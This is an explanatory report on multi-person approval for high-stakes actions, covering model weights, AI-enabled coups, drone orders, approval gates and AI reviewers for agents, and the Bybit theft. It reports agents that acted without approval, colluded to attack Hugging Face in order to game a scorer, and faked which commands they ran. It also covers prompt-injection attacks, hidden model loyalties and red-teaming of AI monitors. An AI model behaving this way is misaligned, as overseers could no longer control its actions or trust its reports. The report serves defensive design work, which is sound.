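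If the key holders disagreed, the model would stay locked. This would protect the public from a rushed release, but the developer could lose its entire investment. Model locking does not stop a company from training a dangerous model, so the proposal combines it with limits on training. Model locking also needs chips that reliably encrypt the weights, so the hardware problems apply here too. *AI Security Priorities* likewise presents hardware custody of weights as a possible basis for international verification, but not as a complete solution.

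### Proofs in place of approvers

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes requiring AI systems to supply a mathematical proof that a proposed action is safe. Under a "provable contract," secure hardware checks the proof against a formal specification before allowing the action. For weights, the specification might allow transfers only to machines that run approved code.

A proof checker can't be bribed, doesn't get tired, and can check actions that no person understands. But it checks only what the specification covers, so power moves to the people who write the specification and can change it. They would need their own signing rule and could deadlock, as the approvers of chip rules could. The checker would also block any action without a valid proof, even an urgent one.

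Tegmark and Omohundro described a path rather than a finished system. They expected such proofs to become increasingly routine with advances in automated theorem proving and in research on how AI models work internally. Even with better theorem provers, people would still have to decide what counts as harm. A transfer could meet every formal condition and still give a dangerous model to the wrong government.

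### A laboratory with two governments

Governments could also control a model jointly by building and guarding it together. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue that the United States and China should jointly back the world's best AI laboratory. The two countries have not set up such a laboratory. Aarne and Petrie consider a broader version that would move all development of the most advanced AI into a shared international project, which they call a significant political ask.

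Aarne and Petrie's plans for chip production suggest how two governments that distrust each other could share a data centre. Each major bloc would keep a representative at the factory at all times, and cameras would monitor production. Each bloc could also supply its own security processor for every device, and the device would lock if the two processors' results differed. This would be two-of-two control in hardware, but both sides would still have to trust the enclosure around the processors. If they couldn't, each could build its own enclosure, with one placed inside the other.

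Whichever country hosted the building could send in troops. If the devices then erased their keys, the host would gain no usable weights, but its partner would also lose the model. To guard against that loss, each government would want a backup it could open alone, and such a backup would end joint control.

### Delay, coercion and government orders

An outside key holder has to be available when the company needs it. A regulator that worked 40 hours a week would be closed 76% of the time. It could staff a duty desk outside those hours, or approve a program in advance and let hardware enforce the decision. Advance approval is much faster, but security staff would still need new approval to repair a flaw in the program, because any change alters the fingerprint the hardware checks.

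Splitting the keys between organizations also doesn't protect them from a government with power over enough of the holders. If two of three holders live in the same country, its government could order or threaten both to hand over their shares. Holders in rival countries are harder to coerce together, but each government could order its own holder to refuse. Raising the number of shares required makes a forced release harder but a forced shutdown easier, so the parties have to decide which they fear more.

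A government can also block a release without holding any key. After an executive order in June 2026, US officials used a nominally voluntary review to delay models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs*. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle* describes US export controls as a de facto licensing system. These powers only work if companies obey, whereas a cryptographic veto would also work against a company that disobeyed, provided it had no other copy of the weights.

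The veto therefore works best for models that developers train after a scheme begins. For earlier models, outside key holders would have to take the developer's word that it had deleted every unencrypted copy, including backups and copies on its cloud providers' machines. States would face the same difficulty with existing chips. Aarne and Petrie propose registering these chips and refitting some with the new mechanism, but they accept that a census could not rule out secret government data centres.

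## Proposals that bind company leaders and government officials

An approval rule that stops a dishonest engineer may not stop the head of the organization, who can overrule or replace the approvers. Some researchers want rules that bind leaders too, mainly because they fear that AI could help a few people seize control of a country.

### Why the power to refuse matters

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that anyone who wants to seize or keep power has always needed many other people to cooperate. Soldiers have to hold the streets, civil servants carry out decrees, and workers keep the economy running. Any of them can refuse, work slowly or warn others. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, some military commanders refused orders. Forethought, the research organization that published *AI-Enabled Coups*, credits those commanders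 with probably preventing something worse in *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*.

If AI could do these people's jobs, a leader would no longer need their consent. The leader might not have to automate the whole army. Sixty soldiers overthrew the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981. Groups this small can succeed if the rest of the armed forces don't intervene.

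Davidson and colleagues describe three ways AI could make a coup easier. AI systems could be openly loyal to one leader, for example if a head of state insisted that military robots put his orders above the law. They could also be secretly loyal to someone. The head of an AI company could tell its AI researchers to hide a loyalty in the next model, which would pass it on to later models until one of them controlled weapons. Finally, a few people could have exclusive access to AI far better than anyone else's at hacking, weapons design or political strategy.

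The argument concerns AI that outperforms top human experts in these fields. A loyal AI system becomes dangerous mainly once armies and governments depend on it. No army has yet replaced its soldiers with AI, but in June 2026 President Trump directed the armed forces and national security agencies to adopt AI faster, according to *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026).

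Automation could also make refusal more reliable. A robot trained to put the law first might reject an illegal order that a frightened conscript would obey, and Davidson and colleagues recommend such training. But a leader may influence how developers train the robot, and could use AI to justify a coup with a legal argument that the robot would accept.

### Which steps would need several approvals

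Davidson and colleagues recommend multi-party authorization for particular steps, usually as one option among several.

| Step | Proposal |
|---|---|
| Ordering a large group of autonomous weapons into action | Approval from several high-ranking officials, possibly with a court veto, or orders that pass through several officers in the normal hierarchy |
| Using a model without guardrails | Permission from several people, or access only through an interface that logs and monitors use |
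| Writing code used to develop a model | Review by several people |
| Using AI for research that could also serve to hide a loyalty or remove guardrails | Sign-off from several people, or logging and later review |
| Running a research project that needs a lot of computing power | Sign-off from more people than a small project needs |
| Making very high-stakes decisions in a single national AI project | Approval from several senior officials, or from the legislature |

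Researchers sometimes need a model without guardrails, which doesn't refuse harmful requests, to find out how much damage a model could do. Davidson and colleagues suggest that companies could avoid making such models, or make them only for specific tests and perhaps delete them afterwards. An approval rule for existing models would leave a gap, because technical staff often fine-tune models in their research and could remove the guardrails that way. Davidson and colleagues call for more research on this problem.

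They say more firmly that security must withstand even the most senior insiders. A chief executive may already have permission to use an unguarded model, or may demand it. RAND's level 3, by contrast, makes an executive one of the people who must approve a copy of the weights. The two positions are compatible only if the other approvers can safely refuse the executive's request.

To detect tampering, the company would take a digital fingerprint of the model immediately after training and store it in several safe places. Comparing fingerprints would expose later changes to the weights, but not a loyalty that someone built in during training. Davidson and colleagues therefore propose dividing development among separate teams and having several people review all the code. They acknowledge that two people could still conspire to write and approve malicious code.

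They also want many people to have access to the most capable AI. This is compatible with RAND's advice to limit access to the weights, because a person can use a model without being able to copy it. Wherever possible, the public would get access to AI that is good at strategy. If that were too risky, the company's board, many of its employees, outside auditors and legislators from several parties would get the same access as the head of state and the company's executives.

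Other capabilities would go to fewer users. People who defend critical systems would get hacking tools before anyone else. Employees and auditors would both have access to the AI that does AI research, because auditors with weaker AI might miss a loyalty that stronger AI had hidden. Military capabilities would stay restricted, and several government bodies would oversee them. Each additional user could misuse the AI or leak its output, but Davidson and colleagues accept some of that risk to lower the risk of a coup.

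### What US policy requires for autonomous weapons

The US military already requires several officials to approve each type of autonomous weapon, but not each order to use one. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) defines these as weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a weapon before formal development. Before it enters service, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, along with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment.

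If the military substantially changes a weapon's intended targets or surroundings, the officials have to review it again. So a drone approved for attacking foreign tanks would presumably need new approval before the army used it against a crowd at home.

Once a system is approved, the directive requires that its design let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it doesn't require a second person to approve an order. In *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic objects that the directive leaves "appropriate" unclear. It also criticizes the provision that lets the deputy secretary of defense waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need.

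All these officials serve under the same president, so the reviews protect better against a badly designed weapon than against a leader who wants to misuse one that works. The directive also exempts autonomous hacking tools, which Davidson and colleagues fear a small group could use to take over other people's weapons.

Forethought points out that the department could rescind the directive at any time. It wants rules that make autonomous weapons harder to use against domestic opponents, and it suggests requiring multi-party authorization, limiting how much autonomous force one person can command, adding technical guardrails, and restricting where the weapons work. It offers these as ideas for others to develop and doesn't specify how many people should approve an order or who they should be.

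The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defense bill proposes a more modest change. It would write the existing reviews into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Operators would have to be able to supervise and stop the weapons, and the military would have to keep records of how the weapons selected targets. The draft would also forbid using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. These provisions would help a human operator intervene, but they wouldn't give a second person a say over the commander's order.

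A 2026 framework for companies that sell AI to governments proposes contracts under which a company would not supply AI for choosing and attacking targets unless an identifiable person made an independent judgement about each attack. Clicking "approve" on targets recommended too fast for anyone to evaluate wouldn't count. The framework requires only one such person per attack, and makes a named commander responsible for the system's overall use.

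Inside the company, a seven-member body would review sensitive contracts within ten working days, or twenty if it needed longer. If it found a violation, the chief executive could still go ahead with the contract after giving a written explanation, and the company's AI staff would learn from an annual report how often this had happened. The body could veto only the removal or weakening of the systems that monitor the AI and can shut it off.

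The framework would also let employees ask whether leaders had overruled the review body on a project and, if so, refuse to work on it. This check would weaken as AI took over employees' work. The review body isn't fully independent, because the company's chief scientist appoints its members and can remove them with a written explanation.

The framework and Forethought disagree about how far a company can police a government. Under the framework, the company keeps the ability to suspend a government customer's AI within 72 hours of finding good reason to suspect a violation. Forethought thinks companies are poorly placed to do this, partly because government contracts often forbid them to keep any data. A company that can switch off a country's weapons also has dangerous power over that country, and Davidson and colleagues count company leaders among the most likely plotters.

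### An order to 2,000 drones

In September 2026, the US defense secretary announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the use of drones and robots across the armed forces (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Pentagon plans to bring its scattered drone programs under the command and send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command's stated mission is mainly to build and supply drones and integrate them into the forces, so its head may not direct all of them in combat, but central control of large drone forces is no longer a remote possibility.

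Suppose a general orders 2,000 armed drones to surround government buildings in the capital, claiming that an armed uprising has begun. The law requires a second key holder to sign any order involving more than 100 drones. The general's staff write the order as the file the drones will execute, including the area, the time limit and the permitted targets. The general signs this file with a cryptographic key, and the second key holder must sign the same file. Each drone checks both signatures before arming. If anyone changes the area or adds a target after the file is signed, the signatures no longer match.

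Another general could hold the second key. He would understand the order and be easy to reach at night, but he might answer to the same superior. A judge would be more independent but might know little about drones. A compromise would be an officer with military training whom the legislature appoints and only the legislature can dismiss. A court could also be allowed to veto the order, as Davidson and colleagues suggest.

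The officer needs to see the order itself, not just the general's summary. She also needs to know whether the weapon's approval covers this use, and she needs evidence of the uprising from someone the general doesn't control, such as the police or the leaders of parliament. If she can see only what the general's staff send her, she can confirm that the order is in the right form but not that the reason given for it is true.

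Her screen should also show the general's other active orders. Otherwise, he could split the 2,000 drones into 20 orders of 100, none of which would need her signature. The law could prevent this by counting all the drones under one person's command at any time. To avoid needing her signature, the general would then have to recruit 20 officers, each commanding 100 drones.

Even this limit may not be enough. If the coup needs only 500 drones, the general needs only five of the 20 officers to obey. If each officer has a 50% chance of obeying an illegal order, the chance that at least five obey is over 99%, even though the chance that all 20 obey is about one in a million. The other officers could use their drones to resist, but the examples of Dahomey and Ghana show that the rest of an army doesn't always intervene. A sensible limit for domestic use would therefore be far below 100 drones per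 officer.

A technician who can install new software on the drones could remove the signature check, so software updates should require two keys as well. The drones also need an off-switch. Davidson and colleagues suggest a remote one, under human control, that doesn't depend on the AI's judgement. An AI company can let one employee shut down a model with little danger, but a plotter with a few loyal drones would benefit from grounding all the others. One person might therefore be allowed to ground a small group, while grounding the whole fleet would require two people.

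### How a leader replaces an unwilling key holder

In October 1973, President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned instead, his deputy also refused, and the third official in line carried out the order that evening. Davidson and colleagues cite the episode as an example of officials refusing unethical instructions, but it also shows that a leader who can keep replacing people may need only one who agrees. The refusals still caused a public outcry, and Nixon resigned within ten months.

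Suppose each candidate for the second key has a 10% chance of approving an illegal order. A leader who must accept the first holder has a 10% chance of getting approval. If the leader can dismiss each holder who refuses and try up to ten candidates, the chance rises to 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Choosing candidates for their loyalty would reduce the number of dismissals needed.

The law could require the legislature's consent to appoint or dismiss a key holder, as Davidson and colleagues suggest for the top posts in a national AI project. It could also make a new holder wait 30 days before using the key, which would prevent a leader from replacing a holder and sending out the drones the same day. Deputies appointed in advance would take over if a holder died or fell ill, so that an enemy couldn't disable the system by killing one person.

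Several institutions could also share the power to appoint key holders. Suppose the president, the legislature and the highest court each choose one of three. The president's appointee always agrees with the president, and each of the others has an independent 10% chance of approving an illegal order. If two signatures are enough, the president can get an illegal order approved with probability 1 − 0.9², or 19%. Requiring all three lowers this to 1%, but then a single absent holder can block a legitimate order.

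A leader may not need to dismiss a key holder. He could offer her a promotion, threaten her family, or wait for her term to end. He could also leave the post vacant and name a loyal acting holder. Counting a vacancy as a refusal would prevent this last tactic, but it would also let a hostile legislature block every large operation by not confirming anyone.

### Speed, loyalty and rule by committee

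Many military commanders would object that a second approval takes too long. AI already puts time pressure on the first approval. At a Washington hearing in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may outpace the people who have to authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Adding a second approver will not help if the first can't keep up.

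The second key holder could approve a mission rather than each shot. In the example, she signs once for an area, a time limit and a set of targets, and the drones then act within those limits. Defence against incoming missiles and drones could be exempt. The Defense Department's directive already exempts many human-supervised defensive systems from its senior reviews, and the contract framework also excludes defence against munitions. Sending 2,000 drones into the capital rarely involves the time pressure that supporters of presidential sole authority cite for nuclear weapons.

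A surprise attack on the country itself is harder to plan for. Davidson and colleagues tentatively suggest banning autonomous weapons from firing on citizens at home, while allowing their use there against foreign invaders or hostile AI systems. The human army would deal with any human insurrection. This would allow a fast response to an invasion, but a plotter could call his opponents foreign agents, so someone else would have to confirm that an invasion was under way, which would again take time.

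Even a fast approval rule could slow the military's adoption of AI. Forethought prefers safeguards that don't significantly reduce what the military can do, since a democracy also has to survive competition with foreign powers.

Another objection is that a leader planning a coup will first make sure the key holders are loyal. Davidson and colleagues admit that a powerful leader could remove many of their safeguards. They reply that many leaders would consider a coup only if an easy opportunity arose, and that other powerful people would resist losing their share of control. A second key also forces the plotter to reveal the plan to someone who might expose it. This reply is convincing for an impulsive leader, but less so for one who spends years appointing allies as key holders.

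Shared control can also create a new ruling group. If three people hold the keys to most of a country's weapons, they could agree to govern it themselves. Davidson and colleagues similarly warn that a committee that interprets the rules for AI systems could stage a coup if every system deferred to it completely. One precaution is to let the additional key holders approve or refuse orders but never issue them. The weapons should also reject clearly illegal orders even when every signature is valid.

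A veto can also help plotters. If rebels seize part of the drone fleet, the elected government may need the rest of it to stop them, and a key holder who sides with the rebels could refuse to sign. Requiring only two of three signatures would let the government act without that person, but it would also let a leader with two loyal key holders ignore the third.

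## Human approval of consequential actions by AI systems

Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act will require at least two people to separately verify and confirm a remote biometric identification before an organization acts on it, according to the text reproduced by the compliance website Blue Note Logic. Each must have the necessary competence, training and authority. Remote biometric identification systems recognize people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their faces or other features with a database.

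Suppose a camera system at a railway station flags a passenger as someone the operator has banned. Two trained employees would have to check the match before staff stopped him. The word "separately" suggests that each should compare the images. If the second employee merely initials the first one's decision, only one person has checked the match.

The rule has a narrow scope. The European Commission says, for example, that a camera comparing people entering a stadium with a blacklist doesn't count as remote identification, because people have to step in front of the camera to get in. Police, border, migration and asylum authorities may also be exempt if EU or national law considers the two-person requirement disproportionate. The law may therefore drop the second check where mistakes do the most harm, since a false match could lead to an arrest or a deportation.

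No organization has to comply with the rule yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Cooley reports that an amendment delaying it took effect six days earlier. The rule will now apply to this group of high-risk systems from 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review.

### One approver or several

Article 14(5) restricts what people do with a system's output, unlike a gate on an AI agent, which restricts the agent's own actions. Official and commercial guidance recommends human approval for agents' important actions but rarely requires two approvers.

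Singapore's government published a framework for AI agents in 2026. It advises organizations to limit what agents can do and to define "significant checkpoints at which human approval is required", according to *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from the country's digital ministry (MDDI). One person can give such approval. According to Mondaq, the framework also recommends regular audits and real-time monitoring, partly because people tend to trust automated systems too much.

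Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, gives its customers more detailed advice in *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*. It advises letting an agent read data without approval and having one reviewer approve low-risk changes. It advises stricter approval for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. Each customer decides whether this means one reviewer, several reviewers or confirmation through a separate channel.

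*AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, part of AWS's reliability advice, allows low-risk, reversible actions to go ahead, allows medium-risk actions with the operator's knowledge, and requires a person to approve high-risk or irreversible ones. A small, easily reversed change would therefore need a reviewer under AWS's security advice but not under its reliability advice.

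| Source | Step | People who must approve |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Acting on a remote biometric identification | At least two, with exceptions |
| Singapore's framework | Significant checkpoints | Human approval, which one person can give |
| AWS, security advice | Low-risk changes | One |
| AWS, security advice | Payments, deletions, outside messages | One or several, as the customer chooses |
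| AWS, reliability advice | High-risk or irreversible actions | Human approval, which one person can give |

A single human approver can stop an agent that misunderstands its task, but a dishonest employee can tell the agent to make a payment and then approve the agent's request.

### What happens at the gate

Suppose an AI agent in a company's accounts department tries to pay a supplier €80,000 into a new bank account. The gate has to assess how much harm the payment could do and whether anyone could reverse it. AWS recommends combining fixed facts, such as the type of action, with circumstances such as the time of day, recent anomalies and the number of similar requests. Counting requests stops the agent from avoiding approval by splitting the €80,000 into small payments.

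AWS advises against letting a language model make the final classification if it reads the same untrusted material as the agent. A fraudulent invoice could contain text that causes the model to classify the payment as routine. Fixed rules should determine the final classification, although a model can suggest one for the rules to check.

The gate then holds the payment. This works only if the agent has no other way to reach the bank, so AWS enforces the rules at a gateway between the agent and its tools. In one of AWS's designs, the reviewer responds in an approval application that holds the credentials needed to release the paused task, so that application needs as much protection as the bank account.

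Reviewers of a payment need to see the exact amount, the account number and whether the account is new. AWS recommends also showing them the agent's reasoning, its data sources, the likely consequences and what the agent has done so far. It warns that review becomes a formality without this context. But the agent's reasoning can also mislead. Anthropic withholds its coding agent's messages from the AI model that checks the agent's commands, because the agent might talk that model into a bad decision, according to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. When two people review a payment, one could look at the invoice and the supplier's records before reading the agent's explanation.

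The approval should cover only this payment. As with the signed drone order, any later change to the amount, account or date should invalidate it. AWS allows standing approvals for routine operations if each is limited to a specific command, set of parameters or resource and someone can revoke it. It rejects blanket approvals for a whole type of action because they effectively end human oversight of those actions.

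If no reviewer answers an approval request in time, AWS recommends passing it to another reviewer or falling back to a safe default, usually blocking the action. The right default depends on the job, because a late payment annoys the supplier, but a delay by an agent that manages a hospital's power supply might do harm. An unused approval should also expire, because new information may emerge before the agent acts. For example, the supplier may report that criminals have sent out false bank details.

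Finally, the gate records who decided, what they decided, and when they received and answered the request. These times can expose careless approval, such as when a reviewer answers 80 payment requests in four minutes, an average of three seconds each.

### A forum post and a break-in

In March 2026, an engineer at Meta used an internal AI agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on a company forum. The agent posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. Slashdot's *Rogue AI Triggers Serious Security Incident At Meta* reports that the answer was meant only for the engineer. Another employee followed the advice, which was wrong, and for nearly two hours employees without authorization could access sensitive company and user data. The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* reports that Meta gave the incident its second-highest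 severity rating and found no evidence that anyone had exploited the access.

A gate that sorts actions by harm and reversibility might well have let the post through, because it was text on an internal forum that anyone could have deleted. The harm came when a person acted on it. Asking the engineer to approve the post would have helped only if he had noticed the error. The company could also have required a second employee to approve any change that gave more people access to sensitive data, whether a colleague or an AI agent suggested it.

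In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of how well they could exploit software flaws. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received impossible tasks. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it.

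The agents recognized that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined anyway. An approval gate that relied on them to notice a forbidden step and ask permission would therefore have failed. A gate has to block such steps from outside the agent. It also has to cover messages between agents, because these agents pooled discoveries and divided up the work in ways that a reviewer looking at one agent at a time could easily have missed.

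In at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that METR's team examined, an agent also made it look as if it had run one command when it had run another. The cases the team noticed were small tests in which the agents were trying to fool the scorer rather than people. But an approver who relied on such a record could approve one action while the agent carried out another. The approver's screen and the log should therefore get their data from a system that the agents cannot alter.

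Even after the event, three investigators who spent six days at OpenAI's offices couldn't read everything themselves. They delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable, and acknowledged that their data missed a small fraction of the activity. Their mandate did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, so the investigation doesn't establish which approval rules were in force or how the agents under investigation got around them.

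### How people answer approval requests

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask users by default before it ran commands or modified files. Anthropic earlier reported that users accepted 93% of these requests, and then reported 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026).

If 97% of commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of commands, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. A better test is how they respond to dangerous commands.

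To test whether people would refuse a dangerous permission request, Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. During each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after at least 50 requests.

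The testers had no project of their own to lose, so engineers at work may refuse more often. But people who know they are being evaluated may also pay more attention than usual. The drop from 17% to 5% is the more useful result for designing a gate, because it suggests that each unnecessary request makes the next necessary one less effective.

Many users had also stopped answering requests. In June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that let some commands run without a request, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any code. About 62% of users had at some point bypassed the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks switched off. Users created these blanket approvals, which AWS advises against,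 to avoid interruptions.

People rejected 39% of the agent's plans for whole tasks but only 3% of its individual requests. Many of the rejected plans were probably unsatisfactory rather than dangerous, so the two figures don't measure the same thing. Still, users must have read the plans to find fault with them. This supports asking people about a few large decisions instead of hundreds of small ones, although a reviewer who approves a plan doesn't know exactly which commands will follow.

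### Anthropic's replacement for the approval click

Anthropic responded by giving most of these decisions to an AI model. On 14 August 2026, "auto mode" became the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, unless users or administrators had chosen another setting. In October, Anthropic announced that it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps.

In auto mode, as Anthropic described it at launch, the agent may read files and edit those inside the user's project without a check. Other actions go to the AI reviewer, which first applies a quick yes-or-no filter that is biased towards blocking. If the filter flags an action, the reviewer reasons more carefully before deciding. The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the web pages and files the agent has read, which may contain malicious instructions.

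If the model blocks a command, the agent looks for a safer way to do the job or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the user has to approve actions again. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. Harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was serious enough to affect a live system occurred in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. This evidence is weaker than the experiment with testers because Anthropic examined only sessions its safety systems had already flagged, an AI model graded the harm, and users may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work.

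### Amazon's case against constant review

In June 2026, Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, argued that people who must repeatedly approve agents' actions soon do the job badly. He compared them to nurses who respond to every alarm on their first day but stop doing so after weeks of false alarms. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention* reports similar views at other companies. Google Cloud's chief operating officer described a move to AI-led defence that humans oversee, and IBM warned that keeping a human in the loop can amount to "liability laundering", in which a company blames the person who clicked "approve" for a mistake that nobody in that position could have caught.

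Brandwine gave no measurements, but the decline in Anthropic's study fits his description. He suggests instead that a named person be responsible for everything an agent does, even if nobody approves each step. Amazon gives every agent its own identity, so its logs show which agent acted and for whom. It also forbids some destructive actions outright and limits each agent's permissions to its task.

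Responsibility may make employees more careful about how they set up an agent, but a log identifies the responsible person only after the damage. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* reports that Amazon also added reviews by senior engineers for changes made with AI, after an AI agent's advice, based on an outdated internal wiki, contributed to lost orders. Holding employees responsible and requiring senior review are compatible if the senior engineers see only the changes that matter.

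In December 2026, AWS announced Greenlight, a service that uses mathematical logic to check agents' actions against a company's rules. AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, explained the need for it by saying that an agent that makes an error in 0.1% of its steps has only about a 35% chance of completing 1,000 steps without one (Mzekandaba, 2026, *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*). If the errors are independent, the exact figure is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. No human reviewer can carefully check 1,000 steps in every task.

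Greenlight drafts its rules from a company's procedures and security standards and from how its agents have behaved. Garman said the logic leaves no way for an agent to break a specified rule. But people still have to choose the rules, as they would with the mathematical proofs that Tegmark and Omohundro proposed. If agents have been paying invoices without checking the account number, Greenlight might treat this as normal. Requiring two people to approve changes to the rules seems more useful than requiring them to approve individual payments, because the rules should change rarely and one bad rule affects every later action.

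### An AI model as the second approver

Anthropic's experiment offers good evidence that, for a stream of routine commands, an AI model is a far better second approver than another tired person. The AI reviewer in auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%, and did equally well late in a session. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers blocked only six that it had allowed. If every command had needed approval from both the AI reviewer and a tester, 943 would have been blocked, or 89.6%. Two testers whose mistakes were independent would have blocked only about 25% (1 − 0.864²).

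A company can also test an AI reviewer much more thoroughly than a human one. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked Anthropic's reviewer with synthetic examples of dangerous agent behaviour. Anthropic then improved the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about the systems it was protecting. Its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across all the attacks, including some Anthropic had never seen.

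An AI reviewer also helped OpenAI's coding agent. In a test commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs hid malicious instructions in material that agents would read. These attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 19% of the time when it had full access and no reviewer, and 5.8% of the time with OpenAI's automatic reviewer. None of the 720 attacks on Anthropic's models in auto mode succeeded. But attacks on its latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even without a reviewer, so there were almost no successful attacks for the reviewer to prevent.

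In the experiment with testers, the AI reviewer missed 116 dangerous commands. The testers should have caught about 16 of these if their mistakes had been unrelated to the model's, but they caught six, evidently because some commands looked harmless to both. A second approver therefore adds less protection than multiplying the two miss rates would suggest, even when one approver is a person and the other is an AI model.

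Two AI models may have even more in common. In auto mode, as in Anthropic's code reviews, one Claude model may share the blind spots of the Claude model it checks. The same model also reviews actions for many users, so an attacker who finds a reliable way past it can use that method against all of them, while a careless employee endangers only the requests they review.

In Anthropic's early tests, the reviewing model missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewing model identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic concluded that the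 reviewing model couldn't simply replace careful human review of high-stakes systems.

AI approvers might also cooperate with the agents they are supposed to check. METR found that the agents in the Hugging Face attack were generally inclined to help their "peers". Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part. But these agents shared a goal and could talk to one another. A reviewer that sees only commands and can answer only yes or no has much less opportunity to conspire.

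An AI model can't be one of the two approvers under the EU rule, which requires "natural persons", or under NIST's definition of dual authorization, which requires people. A practical reason to require people is that, as Brandwine pointed out, they fear losing their jobs or going to prison, and AI agents don't. A court can also question a human approver and hold that person responsible.

An AI reviewer of this kind is also a poor defence against insiders, because it mainly checks whether the agent is doing what the user wants. A dishonest engineer's instruction to copy confidential files would pass that check. Anthropic's reviewer blocks the agent from sending code or secrets outside the company even when the user requests it, but the engineer can leave auto mode or run the command without the agent. Only a control the engineer can't bypass, such as a server that requires another employee's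 approval before the files can be copied, would still apply.

For high-stakes actions, a company could give an AI model a veto without counting its approval towards the required number. For example, two people would have to agree to an €80,000 payment, and the model could stop it if both had overlooked that the account number was new. In Anthropic's test, an AI reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions, so people would sometimes need to overrule the model. Overruling it should also take two people, because if one employee could dismiss the warning alone, the veto would offer no protection against that employee.

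## When several approvers all approve the wrong thing

Having two people check a payment offers little protection if the same tampered screen shows both of them a false account number. In February 2025, a deception of this kind cost the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit about $1.5 billion. Three years earlier, thieves were able to rob the network behind an online game because one company's computers could produce most of the required signatures. More everyday evidence comes from hospitals, where researchers have watched nurses check each other's work thousands of times.

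### Three signatures at Bybit

Bybit kept a large store of ether, a widely used cryptocurrency, in a digital wallet. Each transaction needed signatures from three of six people, according to Curvegrid's *The ByBit Safe{Wallet} Hack* (2025). CSIS's *The ByBit Heist and the Future of U.S. Crypto Regulation* explains that Bybit used several signatures to avoid a single point of failure. But the signers all relied on the same web page, part of a free product from a supplier called Safe, to see each transaction before they signed it.

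On 21 February, Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, and two other executives signed what looked like a routine transfer between the company's own accounts. Half an hour later, the chief financial officer phoned Zhou to say the ether was gone, according to Oman Observer's *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025). North Korean hackers had taken it, according to the FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025).

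The hackers had broken into a Safe developer's computer, as the Safe Ecosystem Foundation confirmed, and used it to alter the web page. The page showed the signers the transfer they expected but sent them a different transaction to sign. Their signatures gave the hackers complete control of the wallet. Sygnia, a security firm that investigated the theft, found the altered code on every computer used to prepare or sign the transaction, according to The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025).

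Sygnia found no sign of a break-in at Bybit itself. In a press release, Bybit (2025) cited such findings and declared itself "100% secure". But Bybit's approval process included Safe's web page, so a break-in at Safe was enough to defeat it.

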